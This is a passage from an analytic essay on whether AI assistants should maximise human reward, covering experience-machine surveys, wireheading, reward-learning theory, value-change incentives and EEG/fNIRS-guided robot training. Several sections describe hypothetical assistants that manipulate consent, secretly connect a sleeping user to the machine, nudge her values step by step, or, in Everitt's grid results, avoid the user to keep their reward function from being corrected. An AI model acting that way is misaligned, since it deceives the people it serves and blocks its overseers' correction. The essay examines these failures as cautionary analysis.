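Many people who refuse the machine don't accept that it works. In Weijers's survey of Nozick's version, 34 per cent of those who refused ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Training in philosophy does not seem to help much. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr found such failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the non-philosophers who did. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the story.

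If the same proportion, 34 per cent, of those who chose reality for Boris were also worried about breakdowns, excluding them would reduce the 45 per cent to about 30 per cent. The true figure may be higher, since Weijers designed the Boris story to prevent such worries.

The thought experiment assumes a perfect machine, but a real one has to be built and might not work. A woman who refuses a real machine because she thinks it will fail may well be right. The assistant can learn from her refusal that she doubts the machine, but not whether she would want one that worked.

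Some people refuse because of their families. One philosopher in Löhr's study wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." To find out how much this matters, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them vastly more enjoyable experiences, free of illness and disability, with enhanced versions of their favourite people. He told them to ignore the effects on anyone else, and 42 per cent said they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would have no further contact with them, and 68 per cent of this group said they should accept.

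Refusals fell from 58 to 32 per cent, so nearly half of the original refusals seem to have depended on the family still being outside. Basil Smith (2011) had already argued that De Brigard's students were not irrational, because they would have lost the people and places they knew by leaving the machine. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, takes this explanation seriously. The explanation fits the Monaco result, since the rich artist would have to start again among strangers.

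If it is right, much of what looked like status quo bias is attachment to particular people. In both of Weijers's versions, the machine offered better copies of the family. Someone who refused only while her real family was outside preferred them to copies whose company she would have enjoyed more, so she valued something besides how her life felt. But her choice also has a hedonistic explanation, because life outside would be lonely, and so less pleasant, after everyone she knew had gone.

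Participants in these surveys are told to ignore their responsibilities because hedonism about well-being is a claim about what is good for one person. The designer of an AI assistant has no reason to ignore those responsibilities, since a woman who turns down the machine only because her son needs her has revealed something important about her objective.

### How hedonists reply

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Silverstein (2000) replies that pleasure shapes all of our desires, including the desire for reality that leads people to refuse the machine. This can be put in terms of reward learning. A child finds that pictures of buns don't fill her up the way real buns do. Later she finds that false friends let her down. After thousands of such lessons, she prefers real things even when nobody has promised her pleasure from them. The machine would be the first place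 where the lesson was wrong, and her refusal would be a good habit applied where it no longer brings her more pleasure.

The encyclopedia objects that Silverstein's argument works only if people always pursue pleasure, and that most people's refusal of the machine is evidence that they don't. To save the theory, he would have to appeal to unconscious desires that nobody has shown to exist. But pleasure can give rise to desires for other things, so the account of reward learning could be true even if people now want reality for its own sake.

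That version of the reply is more plausible, but it does little to support the reward proposal. If reward has taught a woman to want real friends, she still wants real friends, and an assistant that gave her simulated ones would not give her what she wants. The origin of her desire also doesn't show that it is mistaken. If wanting reality is suspect because it started as a means to pleasure, then wanting pleasure should be suspect too, because it started as a means to having descendants.

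Silverstein's view also gets more modest support from the possibility that some people refuse the machine because the thought of being connected is unpleasant now, much as people put off going to the dentist even when they know they will be glad they went. Nozick told people to disregard this feeling, but some may not, and nobody has measured how many refuse because of it.

Other hedonists, including Roger Crisp and Fred Feldman, reply that desiring something does not make it good for us. A smoker's desire for cigarettes does not make them good for her. A woman may want her grandchildren to do well long after she dies, but it is at least debatable whether their success then would benefit her. A hedonist who accepts this can grant every survey result and say that people want reality and are entitled to want it, but that it adds nothing to their well-being. This is a good reply to the argument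 that the machine would be bad for people, but it does not address the argument that an assistant should serve what they want.

Crisp also asks us to compare two lives that feel exactly the same. One person writes a great novel and makes important scientific discoveries, while the other is in a machine and only seems to do these things. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, and most of us find this hard to believe. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) suggest that morality is influencing our judgment, because only the real scientist helps anyone else.

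This explanation works less well for an example from Shelly Kagan. A businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version, he is just as happy, but they are only pretending to love and respect him, for their own gain. He might do as much good for others in both versions, yet his life seems to have gone worse for him in the second.

The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology and openly accepts engineered bliss. He hopes future people will live on gradients of bliss, always happy but happier at some times than at others. They would not need a tank, because they could change how they feel and still live in the world. Pearce can say that anyone who refused such a life would be refusing something very good.

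*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay from the blog Qualia Computing, defends a similar aim. It distinguishes three kinds of euphoria, which are fast (as with stimulants), slow (as with opioids or a hug), and spiritual, which depends on how a person sees the big picture. Drugs that produce the fast or slow kind weaken with each use, and stopping them brings on the opposite feeling. The essay claims that electrodes in the nucleus accumbens avoid both problems, but that animals and some people then neglect everything else. It also claims that people with these electrodes can usually leave the button alone when they already feel good, which is more optimistic than the case of the woman who stimulated herself all day at home would suggest.

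Fast euphoria is also dangerous because it reinforces whatever a person is doing at the time. Someone on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. The essay warns that raising pleasure this way tends to make people more impulsive and to "mess up one's preference architecture". Its subject is how a person could wirehead *herself* without regretting it. So even this defence of wireheading does not support an assistant that simply turns up the reward signal, still less one that does so without asking.

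Few people seem enthusiastic about pure bliss. Inglis (2021) described a machine that gives a constant heroin-like high, with no simulated world, and imagined every sentient being connected to it. Only 5.3 per cent of people at a Chinese university thought this was a good future to aim for. But they were judging a future for everyone, so their answers may reflect moral opinions as well as views about well-being. Pearce proposes gradients of bliss instead, which people might like more.

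### May the assistant connect someone who refuses?

Even if the hedonists are right and the machine would give the gardener the best life she could have, it doesn't follow that an assistant may put her in it. Hedonism about well-being is a theory of what makes her life go well, not of who gets to decide. Similarly, when a competent adult refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons, a doctor may be sure that the transfusion would be better for the patient and still have no right to give it.

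A hedonist can have several reasons to forbid an assistant from connecting people to the machine against their will. She may think that people have a right to decide what happens to their bodies and lives, even if they choose badly. She may doubt that the assistant knows enough, since it could be wrong about the machine or about hedonism. Or she may worry that if assistants did this, everyone would live in fear of them.

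The appeal to fear is the weakest of these, because it would not stop an assistant that acted in secret. It also matters whether the hedonist is a hedonistic utilitarian, who believes the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure for everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a person would usually refuse the machine for herself, because by staying outside she could persuade two or more other people to connect. An assistant that reasoned this way would not object to the machine itself, and if it could keep the machines running, it might try to connect everyone.

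Someone can also think that life in the machine is poor and still think that an assistant should help a person who understands the machine and wants to enter. If Weijers's 42 per cent meant what they said, many people may want to enter. But an assistant should be careful about when to take them at their word, because in his survey, people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more likely to say that they should accept. Weijers tested many traits and admitted that he was fishing for connections, so this one may be chance. If it is real, treating the person's depression would be a better response to some requests for the machine.

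Designers might have an assistant maximise felt reward while forbidding it to connect anyone to the experience machine without their agreement. The assistant would then have a reason to get that agreement by any means the rule allowed. It could wait to ask until someone was having a bad week, or describe their real prospects as bleakly as the facts permitted.

The assistant could do even better if the rule let it ask afterwards. Suppose it connected the gardener to a copy of her own life while she slept and told her the next morning. If she responded like De Brigard's students, she would have a roughly even chance of choosing to stay, and a much higher chance if the assistant told her that a prison cell was waiting outside. In Nozick's 1989 version of the machine, people do not remember entering. An assistant using that version could promise to release the gardener whenever she asked, but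 she would never ask because she would not know she was inside.

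## Can the assistant serve what reward has taught people to value instead?

Reward helped teach the gardener to love her garden, yet she doesn't want an electrode that might give her far more reward than the garden ever has. Some writers on AI and the brain explain this by saying that learning from reward mostly makes people want things other than reward. If they are right, an assistant could serve those things instead, and refuse to change her brain in ways she would now reject.

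### Learning from reward without wanting it

A model-based reinforcement learning (RL) system predicts the results of its actions before choosing one. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a human brain, describes such a system as a planner whose desires another process keeps editing. The planner imagines what each plan would lead to and picks the one it desires most. The editing process, which Byrnes calls a "little demon", compares how much the planner desired something with the reward that followed, and adjusts the desire to reduce the difference.

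Suppose a woman looks forward to a party with 10 points of desire, and it brings a reward of −5. The editing process has no information about what a party is or why this one went badly, so it follows a rule of thumb, such as lowering the desirability of whatever she was thinking about at the time. Over many corrections, her desires come to match the rewards she has received. But she can only guess the reward for something she hasn't tried, as people guess whether a film will be as good the second time.

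This system as a whole gets better at obtaining reward. But the planner makes the choices, and it aims for parties, films and friends. It will seek reward itself only if the editing process has made the idea of reward desirable, and Byrnes gives reasons to expect little of this.

One is timing. If the process mainly credits what was on a person's mind just before an unexpected reward, thoughts about the reward itself tend to come too late. Another is a principle Byrnes calls "finders keepers". A child learns early that candy brings a certain reward. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain go with the same reward. She already predicts the reward from the candy, so there is no error to correct, and the new fact does not make her want the signals. Byrnes relates this to what psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little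 about a sound that later accompanies the light.

A simple learning rule shows the effect, with numbers that are not from Byrnes. After each reward, everything the child is thinking about gains value equal to half the error, which is the reward minus the total she predicted. If candy gives a reward of 10, its value rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and on towards 10. Once its value is practically 10, she can think about brain signals while she eats and the signals will gain almost nothing, because the error is about 10 − (10 + 0) = 0. If she had thought about both from the first piece, each would have gained 5, and she would now want both.

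Under the same rule, this protection ends once she tries the electrode. If it gives 100 when she predicted 0, the error is 100, and everything on her mind at the time gains 50. So Byrnes's account explains why people don't go looking for an electrode, but not why someone who had tried one would turn it down. Drugs fit this pattern, since people become addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it. The assistant therefore couldn't offer the gardener a free trial as a neutral way to find out what she wants, because the trial might create the desire.

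Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, which is wanting reward and nothing else. People are sometimes thinking about reward when it arrives, so the brain learns to value the idea of reward somewhat, but it also learns to value things like food and friendship. He therefore expects nearly everyone to have the weak drive but almost nobody to have the strong one. The surveys provide limited support for this: about half of people would take a pill that made their experiences more pleasant, while far fewer would give up the real world for life in a tank. Byrnes adds that felt pleasure has a complicated relation to the reward signal, so wanting to feel good may not be quite the same as wanting reward.

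### Turner's essay and its corrections

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, reaches a similar conclusion about artificial agents and often argues from human examples. In one of them, a woman goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite brings reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". The reward would strengthen "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if she had been thinking that. Turner accepts that someone who often thought that way could come to care about reward for its own sake, but he doesn't think most people do.

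Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms will eventually learn the behaviour that brings the most reward. Turner notes that if these theorems applied to people, a woman who had never touched cocaine would eventually cross the world to get some. They don't apply because they require the learner to explore widely enough to discover every reward, and a creature that tried every action at least once would soon die.

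He also suggests that people avoid wireheading because of what they already care about. Someone who loves dogs can foresee that she would stop looking after them if she spent her days pressing a button. An answer to the forum question *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* makes the bolder claim that people shy away from wireheading because it would leave most of their brain circuits idle. On this account, the brain prunes circuits that it doesn't use, so the circuits that last tend to be those that lead a person to keep using them.

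Another user called this a strong claim and offered a simpler explanation: wireheading leaves a person weak and vulnerable, so it reduces her pleasure later. The reply was to imagine a pleasure-maximising AI that wireheads people and guarantees them a great deal of pleasure permanently. Nobody is vulnerable in that case, but wireheading still seems wrong. The assistant's situation is the same. Turner's point about the dogs still holds here because the dogs still go unfed, and it doesn't depend on a theory about which circuits last.

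Turner has since corrected the essay twice. In November 2022 he withdrew a claim that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, saying it was not generally true of the training methods he was discussing. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about "model-free" methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour without giving it a model for predicting consequences. People do predict consequences, at least when a decision matters to them. So the essay applies less to people than its examples suggest, and Byrnes's account, which includes a planner, is the better guide to them.

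Turner makes another concession in a footnote to the essay. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the pizza to the pizza without reward. He admits that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza that gave them no pleasure. Turner doesn't think pleasure is the same as the brain's prediction error, but if pleasure is anything like reward, people are reward optimisers about pizza, though perhaps not about everything. Many mothers would rather their children were well, even if they never heard of it, than have the pleasure of believing it. An assistant would have to learn which things a person wants for the pleasure they give and which she wants for their own sake.

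### Are people just bad at seeking reward?

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks that people do pursue reward, but badly. He was answering *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay. The question notes that the writer Gwern also disagreed with Turner and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Herd says that nobody can add up all the reward a plan would bring, so a person pictures a few vivid outcomes and roughly averages how good they seem. When she imagines entering an experience machine, she pictures the family she would leave behind so vividly that it outweighs years of pleasure she can barely picture. Herd concludes that the more rational and capable people are, the more strictly they will pursue reward.

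Weijers's survey partly fits this, because more people said they should enter the machine when their families had already entered machines of their own. But that result is just as consistent with people simply caring about their families. Another forum user replied to Herd that many very rational people give up reward for what they value most. He added that someone who plans carefully for decades of pleasure has to put aside what she feels like doing now for the sake of a much later self, and that this is already close to caring about somebody else.

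Herd and Byrnes disagree most clearly about a person who knows that an electrode would be more rewarding than anything in her life. Herd's view implies that she should start to want it once she pictures this vividly enough, while Byrnes's implies that knowing this will make little difference, because only reward she has experienced changes what she wants. Most people believe that heroin feels wonderful and still don't want any, which favours Byrnes, though Herd can answer that they are also picturing withdrawal. A drug with no bad effects would be a better test, but nobody seems to have measured whether people want such a drug more as they understand it better.

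A footnote in Herd's post, *Human preferences as RL critic values*, complicates his view. The dopamine response to a reward is scaled to recent experience. If an animal has never had more than four food pellets, four produce a large response, but if it has recently had ten, four produce only about 4/10 of that response. Herd infers that people aren't maximising any single quantity, because what counts as a large reward depends on what came before. If he is right, it is hard to say what a perfectly rational reward seeker would seek.

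### Where the dislike of heroin is stored

In that post, Herd argues for the view, discussed earlier, that human preferences are a critic's estimates. A commenter raised the objection about heroin, attributing his dislike of the drug to the actor, the part of the system that chooses what to do. Someone who studied his reward circuitry apart from the rest of his brain would find a strong response to heroin and would not have the information needed to learn his values.

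Herd replied that the critic is still in charge when a person pictures the consequences of taking the drug, but that if she doesn't think of them, her decision rests on the critic's prediction that the drug will be wonderful. The commenter also thought that if he became an addict, his new love of heroin would be in the actor. Herd thought it would be in both the actor and the critic, and that the critic would probably change faster.

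On either view the dislike is learned, so an assistant that read only the innate response to heroin would miss it.

The commenter also explained why innate reward and values would differ even without drugs. Evolution could not build a brain that recognised every useful achievement in advance, so innate rewards guide a learner towards good things in small steps, like a teacher's curriculum. He thought these rewards have "a sort of planned obsolescence". A toddler who delights in stacking blocks is learning to use her hands, and by twenty she no longer needs the blocks. If some of the delight is innate and never quite fades, an assistant that served innate reward might still give her blocks when she is an adult.

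### Judging every change by present values

An assistant that serves learned values can still go wrong if it is able to change them. It could satisfy the gardener by making her love whatever is easiest to provide. Sotala wants to prevent this by having the AI evaluate its own actions the same way it evaluates everything else. Before rewriting someone's brain, it would check whether she would approve, given her current values. If she wouldn't, it would not make the change, however much she would enjoy the result.

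Everitt and colleagues analyse the same idea for artificial agents and trace it to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for programs that can rewrite their own code. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it will receive, each calculated by whatever reward function it has at the time:

Σ R(s_t; θ_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, and θ_t is the setting of the reward function at that time. Such an agent gains by changing θ to something generous. Schmidhuber's alternative scores every future state with the function the agent has now:

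Σ R(s_t; θ_now)

In the gardener's case, θ stands for her values. Suppose that over the next ten afternoons the assistant can either help in her garden, which she values at 5 an afternoon, or alter her brain so that she adores lying in a bare room, which she would then value at 20 an afternoon.

| Plan | Scored by the values she will have | Scored by her present values |
|---|---|---|
| Ten afternoons in the garden | 50 | 50 |
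| Alter her brain, then ten afternoons in the bare room | 200 | 0 |

Under the changed scoring, the assistant gains nothing from making the user easier to please later. It therefore has no reason to operate, and it doesn't need a ban on electrodes or a definition of "direct" stimulation.

But Everitt and colleagues found that the rule has two versions that behave very differently. They tested it on a variant of their grid of rocks and diamonds, in which the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. A user standing on one of the squares will correct the function to favour diamonds if the agent passes by.

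| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up whatever rewards it will receive | Sets rocks and diamonds both to +1 | Both |
| Uses its present function and foresees that a new one would change its later choices | Avoids the user | Rocks |
| Uses its present function and plans as if it would never change | Neither avoids the user nor tampers | Diamonds |

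The agent that foresees the change protects the current values even when they are mistaken. An assistant built this way would have a reason to keep the gardener as she is, for example by not mentioning a pottery class that might draw her away from her roses. The agent that ignores the change has no such reason, but it can end up undoing its own work, carrying rocks into the goal area and later taking them out to make room for diamonds. An assistant built this way would plant the gardener an orchard that takes ten years to mature, even if she were moving to the city in a month.

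Everitt and colleagues show that the agent that ignores change has no reason to influence its reward function. Their result assumes that the function doesn't affect the world and that it scores only the state of the world, not what the reward function will be later. Neither assumption holds for a person's values. A person acts on her values, so changing them changes the world. Suppose she wants money for her daughter's education and would earn more if she loved her job. Then even an assistant that judges by her present values has a reason to make her love her job.

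She also cares about what she will value in the future. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. Sotala's safeguard depends on people having such concerns. If the woman's values covered only her daughter's education, they would give the assistant no reason to avoid changing how she feels about her job.

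Sotala's proposal is also weak because the AI may judge unfamiliar scenarios by how much reward they would bring. Brain electrodes are unfamiliar to nearly everyone, and the AI would estimate the reward from one as enormous. The safeguard therefore has to override that estimate, which it can do only if the person already has some view about electrodes.

### A drug the person approves of

A woman who has used heroin for three years might enjoy it, feel no shame about it and intend to carry on. An assistant that judged everything by her present values would get her the heroin and refuse to have her craving removed. If it had met her four years earlier, when the idea of using heroin disgusted her, it would have kept the drug away from her. Such an assistant protects whatever values a person has at the time, including those a drug has produced.

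A designer could tell the assistant to serve the values a heroin user held before she took the drug. But having a child is also an overwhelming experience that changes what people care about, and few people think an assistant should serve a mother as if she were still childless. The designer needs a reason to discount the first change and accept the second. The women's present values don't provide one, because each woman approves of her own change. Reward doesn't provide one either, because heroin also produces a lot of it.

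Many addicts do not approve of their addiction, and for them the rule should do better. But craving is a present desire too. Byrnes uses "desire" for everything that moves a person to act, from wanting to get out of debt to being unable to resist another cigarette. Suppose the wish to quit counts for −6 all day, while the craving counts for +2 in the morning and +9 in the evening. An assistant that added them up would throw the drug away in the morning, when the total is −4, and go out for more in the evening, when it is +3. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus went back and forth in much the same way.

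Byrnes thinks desires change like this within a day because the brain first predicts what a plan would bring, such as food or salt, and then weighs each prediction by the body's current needs. A plan to eat therefore scores higher when a person is hungry and lower when she is full. This could also explain why a salt shortage made one lever attractive to Mike Robinson and Berridge's rats and left the others as they were, since only the prediction of salt would count for more. Craving may work similarly, though Byrnes doesn't claim this.

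If so, the assistant has to count her wish to quit among her "present values" and leave out the craving, even though both are real and learned, and the craving is often stronger. Her present values therefore cannot mean whatever she would choose this minute. Sotala's framework leaves such conflicts partly unexplained, so it offers limited help in telling a value from a compulsion. The best evidence of what she values is probably what she says when she is calm and has thought about it. That would help the addict who wants to stop, but not the woman who is content with heroin.

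### Small steps that she approves

Serving someone's present values can also fail to protect them if those values change a little at a time. Suppose a mother spends twenty hours a week with her children and values each hour at 10. An assistant proposes that she give up one of those hours for something worth slightly more than 10, perhaps a more interesting job. She agrees. With less time together, she comes to value each remaining hour 10 per cent less, and she hardly notices. The next proposal has to offer only a little over 9, and the one after that a little over 8.1.

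After ten steps she has given up ten hours, worth 100 by the values she started with, for benefits worth about 65. She would have turned down the whole bargain at the beginning, yet she approved every step, and by the end an hour with her children is worth only about 3.5 to her. This example is not from the cited sources, but it describes what Byrnes said he would mind.

An assistant that planned as if the mother's values would never change would not foresee this. It would take the first step for a small gain, expecting to decline the second. An assistant that foresaw how her values would change could compare 65 with 100 and decline the first step. But that is the version that avoided the user to keep collecting rocks. The foresight that would protect the mother from drifting away from her children would also give the assistant a reason to shield her from friends, books and arguments that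 might change her mind about anything.

It is troubling for an assistant to choose the steps by which a person's values change, even though values also drift without one and usually nobody minds. Sotala notes that the order in which a person faces moral dilemmas may affect the values she ends up with, because an intuition that is overridden in one dilemma may be weaker in the next. If a man first decides to report a friend's fraud, loyalty may matter less to him when his brother later needs an alibi. If he had faced his brother's request first, he might have ended up more loyal and less honest. An assistant that arranges which questions he thinks about can therefore influence his answers without telling him anything false.

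Sotala suggests that if a person's values could develop in several directions, the AI might nudge her towards the set that is easiest to satisfy, as long as her existing values allow it. He accepts that some people would rather settle conflicts between their values themselves. But such nudging falls under Russell's warning about machines that change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and her permission does little to protect her if the assistant asks for it one small step at a time.

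Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative that would remove the agent's incentive to steer people's values. The agent serves the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. For the mother, the assistant would estimate what she would value today if it had only ever ordered her groceries, and then serve those values. It would gain nothing by changing her, because the values it serves don't depend on how it actually influences her. It would also let her values develop, unlike a rule that froze them on the first day.

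The drawback is that the assistant must predict a life she never led. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent can learn to do this if the process that updates its reward function works the same way in the real case and the imagined one. That condition is hard to meet over ten years of motherhood. If the assistant helped her through a divorce and she is wiser for it, she also may not want it to serve the person she would have been without its help.

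### Growth that nobody can foresee

Some changes are worth making even though a person cannot see why beforehand. On Byrnes's account, desires attach only to concepts the planner already has, so a woman who has never played music with other people cannot want the experience of playing in a string quartet. By her present values, learning the cello would just mean several years of making unpleasant noise. An assistant that served only those values would never suggest it, even though she might later consider it the best decision of her life.

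She may have a more general wish to grow, which can partly justify changes she hasn't specifically approved. Students go to university partly because they expect it to change them in ways they can't describe. Sotala similarly allows that someone may want her values to develop towards an ideal, such as doing the most good. She would then approve the process without knowing the result. But an assistant could interpret the same wish as permission for nearly anything. Her approval afterwards would not show that it had understood her correctly, since the contented heroin user also approves of what happened to her.

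Predicted reward could help choose among the possibilities, as Sotala suggests for unfamiliar scenarios. If the assistant can tell that the woman finds harmony and company rewarding, it has a reason to mention the cello. But it has a stronger reason to recommend a new drug that she has never heard of, because the drug's predicted reward is higher. Her present values would rule the drug out if the assistant described it as something that acts directly on her reward system, but might not if it described the drug as a treatment that helps people enjoy their evenings. Byrnes expects this kind of inconsistency in any such learner, because nothing guarantees that a plan will seem equally desirable under every way of thinking about it. How well her present values protect her therefore depends on how the assistant describes the drug.

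If the designer responds by forbidding every change that she can't foresee and approve in detail, she creates what Sotala calls value lock-in, where an AI learns one set of values and keeps enforcing it after people's values have changed. This would be a serious loss for a teenager, but perhaps not for a woman of eighty.

Ordinary growth seems to avoid both extremes. The forum answer about brain circuits in *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* describes someone who has believed since childhood that stealing is wrong and who then meets utilitarianism, which might approve of robbing a bank to help the poor. She can reject the new theory, use it only for questions such as where to donate, or adopt a version that includes a rule against theft. Her old values influence what she accepts, but they don't stop her from learning. This suggests that an assistant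 should tell her about utilitarianism, or the cello, and leave the rest to her. That would limit the assistant even when another action would better serve her reward function or her present values. For example, it would not pressure her to take up the cello, even if it was right that a little pressure would get her playing sooner.

### What is left for reward to do

An assistant that serves present values in this way no longer has reward as its objective, but it can still use reward to make predictions. It could warn the gardener that trying a drug once may leave her wanting more, or tell the mother that people who take jobs like the one she has been offered often come to care less about being at home.

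Even if a person's values are rough estimates of future reward, as on Herd's view, reward need not be the right goal for an assistant. The worry is that an assistant that served her values would be serving her mistakes, and that correcting those mistakes might lead to the electrode. De Font Reaulx's slides cite recent work by Sripada for the claim that minds carry simple representations of expected value, which steer behaviour. But craving steers behaviour too, so this evidence doesn't show that whatever the brain is estimating should be the goal. Innate reward itself began as a rough guide to fitness, yet nobody proposes to correct people's love of their adopted children because it doesn't track shared genes.

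The remaining target is close to Russell's preferences over future lives, but it adds a theory of how those preferences form. An assistant with this target should sometimes act against its own forecast of reward. The woman who visits her father every Sunday gets little pleasure from it, and an assistant that could predict her reward perfectly would know that she'd be happier at home. It should still drive her to her father's, and it should remind her about the visits if she were about to accept a job with Sunday shifts.

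## What has happened when systems were trained on measured human reactions?

No assistant in use reads a person's dopamine, so nobody has tested the reward proposal directly. But engineers have trained machines on other signs that a person likes or dislikes what a machine does, such as electrical activity on the scalp, blood flow in the brain, pulse, and clicks on a thumbs-up button. None of these is the reward signal, so these cases bear on the proposal only by analogy. They still give some idea of how well anyone can measure a reaction and how a machine behaves when its reward depends on such reactions.

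### A driver's pulse

An early example is *Visceral Machines* (2018), which used people's pulses to train a simulated car. When a person is startled or anxious, the body sends blood away from the hands and feet to the muscles and vital organs, so each pulse beat measured in the hands or feet becomes smaller. The researchers recorded this in people using a driving simulator and trained a neural network to predict it. They then added the prediction to the car's ordinary reward, such as a reward for speed. This rewarded the car for avoiding situations that would frighten a driver, without needing a driver in the car during training.

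Pulse is a measure of alarm, which is closer to an impulse than to a considered judgment. A passenger who is late for a flight might accept some alarm to get there faster, but a measurement of her pulse would not show that.

### A brain's response to a robot's mistake

More recent work measures people's reactions in the brain. When a person sees a robot make a mistake, her brain produces a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. Electrodes on the scalp can detect this response (a method called EEG) without her having to press a button or say anything.

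In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) turned this response into a reward for a simulated robot arm, which had to carry a can past several other objects. They trained a small neural network, the decoder, to estimate from two seconds of EEG the probability p that the person had just seen an error. They combined 1 − p, the reward for that moment, with an ordinary reward for finishing the task and a penalty for collisions. The decoder was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most of the 12 people whose recordings they used.

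In the last third of training, arms that learned only from success and collisions never completed the task. Arms that also had the brain signal completed it 39 per cent of the time, and arms with a hand-made reward for staying close to an expert's path 54 per cent. Kim and colleagues describe the last two results as comparable. That is a generous description of a 15-point gap, though both results varied a lot from run to run.

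The recordings came from an earlier experiment in which the 12 people watched a real robot. None of them saw the simulated arm, so their opinions of its movements can't have determined which recording went with which movement. The study is good evidence that a robot can learn from a signal this noisy, but not that the arm learned what those 12 people wanted.

A second paper from the same laboratory, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied how much the brain signal counted. Here the reward from the brain was 0.5 − p, so an action that probably looked wrong cost the arm something and one that probably looked fine earned it something:

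total reward = ordinary reward + α(0.5 − p)

If the decoder gives an 80 per cent probability that the person saw an error and the weight α is 0.3, the arm loses 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A moderate weight helped, but the largest weight did worse than no brain signal. The spreads are very wide (the standard figure for success at 0.3 is 37 per cent plus or minus 45), so the order of the middle rows means little. Kim and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious, which fits the low number of collisions in the last row. The formula may also be part of the reason, because an arm that hardly moves makes few visible mistakes and could collect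 a small positive reward at every step without picking anything up.

In the earlier paper, by contrast, the largest weight tried, 0.7, gave the best results. The two studies calculated the brain reward differently and trained for different lengths of time, so their weights are not on the same scale. Even so, this work doesn't establish which weight is best.

Error potentials have another limitation as a target. People in the original experiment produced them when the robot violated their expectations. If the response depends on expectation, as bursts of dopamine seem to, someone used to a clumsy robot may stop producing it, and the robot's reward would rise without its work improving.

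### Blood flow, and whose standard it measures

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used a slower signal: changes in blood flow in the prefrontal cortex, measured with light by functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). The recordings came from 21 people aged 19 to 27 who had either watched a simulated robot try to pick up a cube or steered it themselves. An earlier paper on this approach, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), had only matched such signals to how well a machine was performing, and called this a first step.

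A decoder sorted the readings by whether the robot's action was good or bad. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.67 and 0.72. With three categories instead of two, the score fell to about 0.5.

Santaniello and colleagues then tried using the decoder's output in different parts of the learning process. Adding it to the robot's reward made little or no difference. Using it to decide which past attempts the robot should study most helped modestly. Using it to adjust the robot's Q-values, its learned estimates of how much reward will follow from each action, helped most. That gain shrank when they deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, so the robot was evidently getting some information from it. The output helped only early in training.

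This result is about the robot's Q-values, not the person's, so it doesn't support serving a person's learned value instead of reward. Adjusting the robot's Q-values probably works better because they influence its choices most directly, which is the explanation Santaniello and colleagues give.

For the reward proposal, it matters more that the decoder's training labels came from comparing the robot's actions with those of a nearly optimal program. Nobody asked the participants what they thought, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not match the participants' own judgment. If a woman preferred a slower robot that kept away from her coffee, the decoder would treat her contentment with a slow movement as a sign of a bad action, or as noise. The method uses her brain signals to measure the robot against the engineers' standard, and it does not reliably measure her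 impulses, enjoyment or considered approval.

In all the robot studies that used brain signals, the recordings were made before training began, so the robot couldn't affect the people it was learning from by frightening them, flattering them or tampering with their electrodes. These studies therefore don't test the wireheading objection.

### An image she is satisfied with

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to an assistant, meant to help people who cannot easily speak or type, such as those with the motor neurone disease ALS. Ten healthy volunteers each looked at 130 computer-generated images, with the text requests that produced them, and rated each image "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The best decoder predicted the rating from EEG with 80.68 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give about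 50.

In the finished system, a person looks at an image while the decoder estimates whether she is satisfied. If the estimate is below 0.5, a language model criticises the image and rewrites the request, and the generator tries again. This repeats until the estimate is at least 0.5 or the system reaches a limit. Zhang and colleagues report that users were more satisfied on average with this loop than without it.

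The labels here are the person's own, which is an improvement over the robot studies, but they record her approval after only a few seconds. The system changes only what it shows her. It doesn't retrain the image generator on her brain signals, and it isn't designed to change her.

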